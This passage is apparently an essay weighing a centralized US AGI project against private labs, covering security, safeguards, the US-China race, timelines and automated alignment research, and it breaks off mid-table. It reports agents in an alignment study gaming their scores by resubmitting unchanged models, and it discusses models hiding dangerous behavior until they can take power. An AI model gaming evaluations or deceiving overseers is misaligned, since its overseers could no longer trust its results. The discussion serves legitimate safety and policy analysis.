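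Competition restrains a lab only while other labs are close behind, though, and a lab that automated its research first might pull far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest several ways to prevent this. For example, a law could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. But competition would then depend on a policy too, and someone would have to enforce it against a company that was rapidly becoming more powerful.

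When superintelligence is close, the safety of either several private labs or a single national project depends on the government enforcing rules. Governments usually find it harder to enforce rules on themselves than on others, which favors private labs as long as the government acts before one of them becomes too powerful to regulate.

### Would one project keep its secrets better?

Merging the labs would leave thieves fewer security systems to attack, and a single project could spend more on each of them. Several readers thought this was a stronger argument for merging than Forethought allowed, because a group of labs is only as secure as its weakest member. Suppose each of three labs has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

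1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent.

A single project with a 20 percent chance of theft would then be an improvement, even though that is twice the risk at any one lab.

Hadshar answered that the labs don't have to match a single project's security if theirs is good enough, and guessed that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels for AI labs, and maybe the fifth. If that reduced each lab's risk of theft to 1 percent, three labs would have a combined risk of only 3 percent, and merging them would gain little.

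A merged project might also be much bigger than the labs it replaced. In Hadshar's example, three labs with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, because the government spends heavily to beat China. If every employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak rises from 26 to 63 percent. Better vetting would lower both figures, but the government could also vet the staff of private labs.

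Hadshar and Davidson think centralization would do more to keep AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which is unusually capable and would have more reason to steal from a project created to beat it. That's a problem for Aschenbrenner, who worries most about Chinese theft. Secrecy should also concern anyone worried about abuse of power, because rules that keep spies out of a site also keep out journalists and independent researchers.

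### "Very unclear", but probably bad

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization would do net harm, mainly because it would concentrate power. They doubt that a merger would lower the risk of an AI takeover enough to make up for this, and they haven't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

They are more confident that the answer is very unclear than they are in their guess. Their guess could be wrong if only a single project can be secured well enough, if regulation fails to stop private labs from cutting corners, or if China responds less than they expect. They also say that whether either arrangement is done well matters much more than the number of projects. Both need a competent government to go well. A government that would run a project badly would probably regulate several labs badly too, so distrust of government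 is a weaker argument for private labs than it first appears.

Some readers thought the analysis neglected the most important effect, that a single project might be far slower. One commenter pointed to fusion power. Many groups were working on it in the 1960s and learning quickly, but then one faction won most of the funding for its preferred reactor and progress nearly stopped. Another commenter replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and other materials, and that the difficulties more likely caused the centralization than resulted from it. So fusion is weak evidence either way. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might also welcome a slow project, unless a less careful one overtook it.

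Another reader thought competence mattered more than structure. Thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs determine how quickly a lab advances, so a badly run project could achieve less than a well-run one even with ten times the budget. A single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competing labs.

If management quality is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, a single project scores 50 on average. Among five independent labs, the best scores 83 on average and the worst scores 17. People who want rapid progress or new ideas should care mostly about the best lab, but those who think one careless lab could kill everyone should care about the worst, which is an argument for a single project.

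Another commenter compared each new AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some misaligned AIs. Daniel Dewey made a similar argument in 2015, showing how quickly small risks add up across many projects. Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned AI would do less harm if it had to compete with powerful aligned ones. Whether that's right depends on how easily aligned AIs could defend people against a misaligned one, which nobody knows.

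The president would choose who ran a national project, so the quality of its management wouldn't be random. One reader started writing a similar analysis in late 2024 but stopped weighing the benefits after concluding that the incoming administration would pick someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

### Safeguards, and who could overrule them

Hastings-Woodhouse's most important proposed safeguard for a centralized project is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal authority to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that going ahead is safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority.

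| Safeguard | What it could do | Who could overrule or disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert board | Refuse permission for the next step | Congress, by changing the law, or a president who replaced the members or defied them |
| Internal audit, perhaps under a special inspector general | Examine how the project manages risk and report failures | A president who fired the inspector, or officials who kept the findings secret |
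| Separate risk team | Estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step | The board and the project's leaders, who could act against its estimates |
| Emergency pause by any technical employee | Halt a training run immediately | Senior staff at first, and finally the board |
| Dissent channel | Have a panel review an employee's objection, anonymously if necessary | The panel, or whoever decides the appeal |

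Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board much like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president chooses that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. If an AGI board followed this model and needed four votes to approve a training run, the president's party couldn't approve one alone, and any two members could block it. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for smaller decisions, such as changing what the technical teams must report. Three members loyal to the president could weaken the reporting rules, leaving the other two with less evidence at the next vote.

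A president could also try to remove the members. In June 2025, President Trump fired a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another agency the proposal uses as a model. He had fired more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office. A court might eventually reinstate a fired member, but the project could finish a training run in the meantime.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the risk team to be separate from the people who manage the risks, because someone who has to decide whether to continue will be tempted to see less danger. But the team's estimates wouldn't bind anyone, and there is no established method for making them. They would mainly serve as a record. A leader who went ahead after reading that the next model had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could hardly claim ignorance later, but that accountability would be of little use if the catastrophe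 happened.

The emergency pause is the hardest safeguard for a leader to anticipate, because any technical employee could use it. Toyota similarly lets any worker on the production line stop it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. But the rule depends on employees paying attention. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made research 30 times faster, humans might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it, and recommends a hard limit on the speedup. Without a limit, employees would no longer understand the work they have the right to stop.

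These safeguards protect better against accidents than against tyranny. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave its strategic uses to other officials. It might therefore accept the safety case for an AI that would help a president cancel an election. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as a serious problem but mostly leaves it outside the proposal. The one exception is advice that the project prepare for an internal coup, which might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Soldiers could stop a group of rogue managers, but if the president led the coup, they would have to act against their own commander in chief.

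Checks outside the project would be harder for a president to remove. Congress could refuse to fund the next data center, and joint ownership would give other governments some influence. These checks depend on the project needing something from outside, so they would weaken as its AI became able to earn money and replace workers.

### Two lessons from the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic in early 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Many people who had called for government control of AI were appalled when officials used it, and the investor Marc Andreessen accused them of hypocrisy. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and has called for more oversight for years, answered that someone can support government control of AI and still object when officials abuse it.

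Wiblin doubts that fear of private superweapons motivated the officials. If it had, they would presumably have regulated the whole industry, but they punished a single company over a contract. They also accepted termination terms from OpenAI that they had called intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander objects that the government turned a defense against foreign spies into a way to destroy any American company whose negotiations went badly. Officials who treat a supplier this way are unlikely to be more patient with a safety board they appointed.

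Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance also exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's argument, because generals who refuse illegal orders don't protect anyone from legal surveillance. AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Wildeford explains in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that the law hasn't caught up with how easy this has become.

The other lesson is that private executives shouldn't decide how a democracy defends itself. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should do so. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought no government would tolerate a company whose power might rival its own. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) suggested government-led model development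 as one way for the military to avoid depending on companies' usage policies.

Few people in AI safety drew that second lesson from the dispute. A commenter on Wiblin's post knew of nobody in the effective altruism community who had taken the government's side, and worried that many were becoming uncritical supporters of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, written two years earlier, is still the best known from someone who worked on alignment.

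Others accepted part of this argument. In Anthropic's statement on the dispute, Amodei agreed that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions, and asked for only two narrow exceptions. Wiblin thought Luckey's worry could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract, but not for trying to destroy the company. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) calls it ironic that Anthropic had helped make the case against itself by warning that frontier AI was too powerful to spread freely. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by Smith wrote that the forum's users had generally considered democratic governments a less imperfect choice than private companies for governing AI, and that the dispute made this view harder to hold.

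In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) trusted neither side. They argued that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should restrict them by law. They also argued that Congress should give companies stronger legal protection when they sell to the government. This seems right, and these laws would be needed with or without nationalization. Limits set by companies proved a weak check because the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. Competition may help expose a lab's misconduct, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a lab that refuses an order.

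Private labs are also less independent than Forethought's comparison might suggest. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned that officials could partially nationalize a company that took the wrong step, or ruin it with the same designation (GZERO Media (2026)). Still, Anthropic publicly refused, survived, and sued the government. Employees of a national project could resign or use the dissent channel, but the government would keep the model.

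Wiblin suggests that a farsighted defense secretary might welcome limits on military AI because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. The same reasoning applies to presidents. If President Trump started a national project in 2027, he would have to hand it over in January 2029, about when Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be underway. Supporters would have to trust the next president as well, without knowing who it will be.

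## Is there a real race between the United States and China?

The case for a national project and the entente strategy both depend on the assumption that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. Good Chinese models are not enough to show this, because Chinese labs could be right behind the American ones while the Chinese government cares mostly about factories and exports. If the Chinese government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, it could also start because Washington acts as if it already is. So it matters how close the labs are, what the Chinese government wants, and whether American talk and action could change that.

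### How far behind are Chinese labs?

Chinese labs are a few months behind American ones by most measures. In May 2026, Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thought the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those labs and would gain from the policies it recommends, so its estimate needs checking against others.

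Most independent comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models is a rough guide to China's position. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 benchmarks, including eight with private questions.

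| Source | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Around spring 2026 | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The lag depends on the day you measure it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Nobody published a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models.

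I'd give the private benchmarks more weight, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

All these figures describe models that the public can use. If an American lab works with a model for four months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the private one, or less if the rival is also holding back a better model. Outsiders can't measure the gap between private models, which is the gap that matters most for an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, comparisons of open models make China look further behind than it is.

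Some people say the gap has already closed. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a difference of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. The scores, 1,503 and 1,464, come from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every score would change the percentage without changing any vote. The 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. That's close, but votes on chat answers don't measure which model could automate AI research.

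### Why isn't the gap bigger?

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China has more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because its labs also use Nvidia chips. Smugglers bring some into the country, and Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on others in Southeast Asian data centers. The bridge-power blueprint puts US AI compute at five times China's. Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much as China if Washington tightens its controls.

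A rough calculation turns these ratios into months. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, while the follower's own compute grows by a factor of *g*. If it starts with *R* times less compute than the leader, it can match the leader's current model after

ln *R* / ln(3*g*) years.

With compute growing fourfold a year, a fivefold disadvantage puts the follower about 8 months behind, and an elevenfold one about 12. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, the delays are 18 and 26 months. Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months is therefore reasonable if the ratio reaches 11. But a fivefold gap should already put China at least 8 months behind, and most of the measured lags are about half that. The calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model, so the measured lags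 may be shorter partly because Chinese labs put in a larger share.

Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up with American ones by copying their models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says the Chinese labs have world-class talent, which could also explain how they keep up. Copying would tie China's pace to America's, as Kokotajlo argues, but a lab that keeps up through skill might take the lead if it got more chips. Chinese executives name the chip shortage as a chief constraint, which is some evidence that export controls work.

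### What does the Chinese state want?

The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering". The government registers models, reviews companies' cybersecurity, sets rules for data, allocates compute, awards contracts, pairs labs with state-owned companies and gives informal instructions. These tools let it make a private company serve national goals while leaving the owners in place, so it has less reason than Washington to seize a lab.

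Seizing an AI lab could also backfire. A state-run lab might lose its best researchers, work more slowly and answer to officials more than to customers, and privileged access to state compute might not make up for this. Chinese officials seem aware of the danger. Their policy documents focus heavily on attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms.

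China's government mostly promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for adoption, with over 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The latest five-year plan, according to The Cairo Review, covers government purchases of computing services, model testing and risk management. These priorities are odd for a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle its competition with the United States, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes chips away from training. However, a secret project would not appear in a published plan.

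Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race is largely an American story. American leaders do talk about a race more openly, while President Xi Jinping talks in public about keeping AI under human control. But speeches are weak evidence of a government's intentions, and Xi would have good reason to sound calm if China were behind.

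Anthropic argues that China is pushing to advance in AI. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its military strategists hope AI will help them catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. The Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants a strong AI industry and a stronger military, but a government could want both without believing in superintelligence.

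An article in the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the military. That doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because an army can download an open model and adapt it without the developer's help. American labs work with their government more directly. The same article says Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

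Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state appears to be. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Because officials can steer Alibaba, they could turn its project into a national one quickly, perhaps without any announcement. On the public evidence, I think the Chinese government wants to lead in AI but hasn't started a crash program to build superintelligence. It could start one much faster than a government without labs like Alibaba's.

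Meanwhile, American and Chinese companies are competing fiercely for customers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, American models accounted for 76 percent of use in September 2025. A year later, Huxiu reports, Chinese models were used about three times as much as American ones. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from a lab, so they overstate China's share of the whole market. But you'd expect cheap, popular models from a country trying to spread AI widely.

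### Could an American project create a Chinese one?

Suppose the president merges the American labs in 2027 and promises to beat China to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as an industrial technology learn that the best-informed government in the world considers it a decisive weapon. They move chips from commercial data centers to a guarded site, bring the top researchers there and stop Chinese labs from publishing. American intelligence agencies notice these changes and wrongly conclude that China was already racing before the merger.

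The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures. One that is close to this scenario is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's. Other triggers, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a lab that resists guidance, could occur without an American project. The two sides already often misread each other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit its use of strategic AI, and American analysts often describe Chinese labs as effectively nationalized.

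If China copied the merger, the United States could lose most of what it had gained. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China, and the largest lab in each country has a quarter of that country's compute. The top American lab then has five times as much as the top Chinese one. If only the United States merges its labs, the merged project has twenty times as much as the top Chinese lab. If China merges its labs too, the American lead falls back to five to one, and both countries have a state project.

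It would be hard to tell afterward who had started it. Imagine an American analyst who sees a 30 percent chance that China will begin a superintelligence project whatever the United States does. If China isn't committed in this way, the analyst gives it an 80 percent chance of starting a project in response to an American one, and 5 percent if Washington holds back. After an American project, the discovery of a Chinese one should raise the analyst's estimate that China was always going to race to only

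0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 35 percent.

If Washington had held back and China had started anyway, the figure would be 90 percent. It is therefore best to find out whether China is racing before the labs merge. Useful signs would include chips disappearing from Chinese companies that complain of a shortage, well-known researchers no longer publishing, and rival labs no longer competing. Records of internal debates would be better evidence, particularly if officials gave American actions as their reason for racing. If China kept racing while the United States held back, that would suggest China was not only reacting.

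The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 is limited evidence of how China responds to American advances in AI. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. Still, China doesn't seem to have started a crash program in response. According to The Cairo Review, Mythos was the main reason AI safety came up when Trump and Xi met the following month. The first response on record was therefore to talk, although a national project would be a much stronger provocation than one private company's model.

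### What did the two governments agree on in 2026?

Trump and Xi decided at that May summit in Beijing to begin new talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials thought Washington could learn from the talks where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. The first session took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and that the talks left out export controls on chips.

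Two days before that session, CNN had reported a near miss. As Huxiu retells it, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked this incident to the warning system, but it shows how AI could start a fight between two countries even if they weren't racing to build it.

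The governments agreed to create the channel when Xi visited Washington later that week, and scheduled another AI dialogue for November. ABC News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shortly before the leaders met again, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

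That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails and a tightening of US chip controls just beforehand. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes Xi calling for coordination on AI safety but doesn't mention guardrails. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI rules. By early December, neither government seemed to have published any results from the separate AI dialogue.

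In the year's talks, the two countries mainly promised to warn each other about accidents. Neither accepted any limit on what it may build. The talks are only weak evidence against a race, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, suggests that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more demanding than a hotline, but it wouldn't cover a model that a lab never releases.

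### Which camp does each answer help?

| | The Chinese state is racing | The Chinese state is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **The US lead is months** | A national project has little time to spend on safety. The best options are stricter chip controls or a deal with strong inspections. | A deal is easier to reach, and an American project might start the race. |
| **The US lead is years** | This is the best case for a national project or the entente strategy. | The United States can slow down by regulating its own labs. |

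The evidence from late 2026 fits the upper right box best, with a lead of months and no clear sign of a Chinese state project. This supports the case for a halt or a joint project that includes China, and weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's plan, which works best under the conditions in the opposite corner. It also weakens the argument that competition with China makes it too risky for the United States to regulate its labs.

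Even if the Chinese government isn't racing to build superintelligence, a long American pause wouldn't be safe, because Chinese companies could keep going for commercial reasons and catch up within months. Washington would still need the Chinese government to stop them. That government would give up less by agreeing to do so if it hasn't staked its security on superintelligence, and its control over its companies would help it keep the agreement.

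Supporters of a national project can still argue that spies and criminals may steal a model whether or not there is a race. They can also argue that Beijing could change course in secret and that Washington might learn of it too late. Both are reasons to improve security and intelligence now. Merging the labs as a precaution is harder to justify, because the merger might itself prompt Beijing to change course.

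## How do timelines and the difficulty of alignment decide the question?

A change in expected timelines or alignment difficulty can move people from one camp to another, even if their views on governments and China stay the same. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 2045 can support a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate. If they come to expect it in 2028, they need something that works within two years, such as a presidential order to merge companies or an agreement among companies to stop training. Their choice also depends on how long they think alignment will take, because a six-month pause is valuable if the work takes five months and nearly useless if it takes thirty years.

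### What if superintelligence is a year away?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave the superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

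The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It combined many test results into one score and estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. Since 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In the forecasters' own model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

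This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but it's weaker evidence for 2027. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. At 1.1, AI would be adding only about 8 percent. METR also concluded that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting details from the public report. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer or a person can check, which is where AI does best.

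The group's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November, the three thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. These are different measures, and most of the revisions point toward earlier dates, but it would still be hard to design an agency or a treaty around a forecast that can shift this much in three months.

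Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

A national project would struggle with the first condition. The AI Futures Project's methods give central estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. If the president started merging the labs in January 2027 and the merger took a year, most of those dates would have passed before it finished. Researchers would be moving to a secure site and waiting for clearances in the months when they most needed to be careful. Aschenbrenner uses short timelines to argue for urgency, but timelines this short are also a reason not to begin a merger.

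Governments can take simpler measures much faster than they can nationalize a company. In June 2026, Anthropic turned off two models in response to a single Commerce Department directive, with no change of ownership. Companies could also stop on their own. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterward.

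Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also wants the labs to pause. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and the labs would have a lot to lose by slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Aschenbrenner shares this fear, but Christiano's pause would give the labs time to improve security before the explosion starts, without requiring them to merge. They would all have to cooperate, though.

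Longer timelines make a treaty more practical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a runaway intelligence explosion from better software within three years (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. If a treaty took three years to negotiate, it would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of arriving before such an explosion by Erdil's estimate, but less than 50 percent by Kokotajlo's. They therefore disagree about what to do this year. Erdil thinks it's too early to pause, while Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially. But they agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may eventually need a global treaty.

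People can support a halt without believing in very short timelines. Barnett and Scher assume only that dangerous systems will arrive within years to decades, and that AI will then go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) agrees with Kokotajlo that superintelligence is more likely to go well if it arrives after 2030. Someone who expects it in 2040 could therefore support strict limits now to keep it from arriving sooner.

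### What if alignment takes decades?

Suppose a rushed project would have two months for alignment work and a project that used its lead would have eight. The extra time prevents a catastrophe only if the work takes between two and eight months. If it takes one month, the rushed project succeeds too, and if it takes ten years, both fail. People who want to spend a national lead on safety are betting that the work will take longer than a rushed project would allow but can be finished within the time the lead provides.

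Much more alignment work could fit in the window if AI did most of the research. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures included deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

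The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted one. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

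Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A smaller experiment came closer to what a national project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the unfinished version's score in a behavioral audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

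These results support the claim that AI could soon fix many known failures within days. They don't show that AI could find a failure nobody knows how to test for, such as a model behaving well only until it can take power. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these cases, but the agents made little effort to hide them.

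AI is worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two research proposals, and their choices were compared with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. The margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may be hardly better than guessing. The test does not rule out rapid improvement, and the researchers' choices could be wrong, because nobody has carried out the proposed research.

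AI does much better when it can measure success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for AI development when given a problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. The two tests measure different skills, so they don't prove that AI is worse at safety research than at making AI more capable. But if the pattern holds, an automated project would get faster at building AI before it got much faster at aligning it.

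That would greatly reduce the value of a pause. Aschenbrenner's six months become five years of progress only if everything in alignment research goes ten times faster. If half of the work still had to go at human speed, the overall speedup would be

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8,

and six months would produce about 11 months of progress.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. A project would have to combine many studies into one estimate of whether the next model was safe. Copies of the same AI would have done much of that research, and they could share blind spots.

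Suppose a project runs three tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each test's misses come from one shared blind spot, all three miss it about 5 percent of the time, or fifty times as often. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. With superintelligence, people might discover the mistake only after they had lost control. A project that slowed down and produced hundreds of reassuring studies could therefore become much more confident without becoming much safer.

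Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research before anyone has good reason to be confident in a solution. If they are right, no plausible national lead would be long enough for that research.

### When would a national project lower the risk?

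The following calculation shows how these beliefs affect the choice. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Let *r* be the risk of losing control if development is rushed and *s* the risk if it slows down. A national project really slows down with probability *q*, and it adds a risk *a* of war or abuse of power. If every catastrophe counts equally and private labs would always rush, the project lowers the total risk only if

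*q* × (*r* − *s*) > *a*.

If *r* is 30 percent, *s* is 15 percent and *a* is 6 percentage points, the project leaves total risk unchanged at *q* = 0.4. If it has an even chance of slowing down (*q* = 0.5), it removes 7.5 points of risk and adds 6, so the total falls from 30 to 28.5 percent. If *q* is only 0.3, it removes 4.5 points and adds 6, so the total rises to 31.5 percent.

That comparison favors the project because it leaves out the possibility that regulation might also slow private labs. If regulation had a 20 percent chance of slowing them just as much, the project would need a *q* above 0.6. This is one reason people who trust regulation more than Aschenbrenner does can accept his account of the danger and still reject his solution.

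Now add an international halt that holds with probability *h*. Suppose a successful halt leaves a total risk of 5 percent, because governments might abuse their new powers or restart development too soon. A failed halt leads to a worse race, with a risk of 35 percent. The total risk is then

5*h* + 35(1 − *h*) = 35 − 30*h* percent.

The halt beats the private race if *h* is above 0.17, and it beats the project with an even chance of slowing down if *h* is above 0.22. It beats a project that is certain to slow down only if *h* is above 0.47.

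The table repeats the comparison with the private race for people who think alignment is easier or harder. It keeps the project's added risk at 6 points and assumes that a failed halt makes the race 5 points riskier. In the last row, a successful halt still leaves a 30 percent risk, because researchers might get alignment wrong even after decades.

| Belief about alignment | *r* | *s* | The project beats a private race if | A halt beats a private race if |
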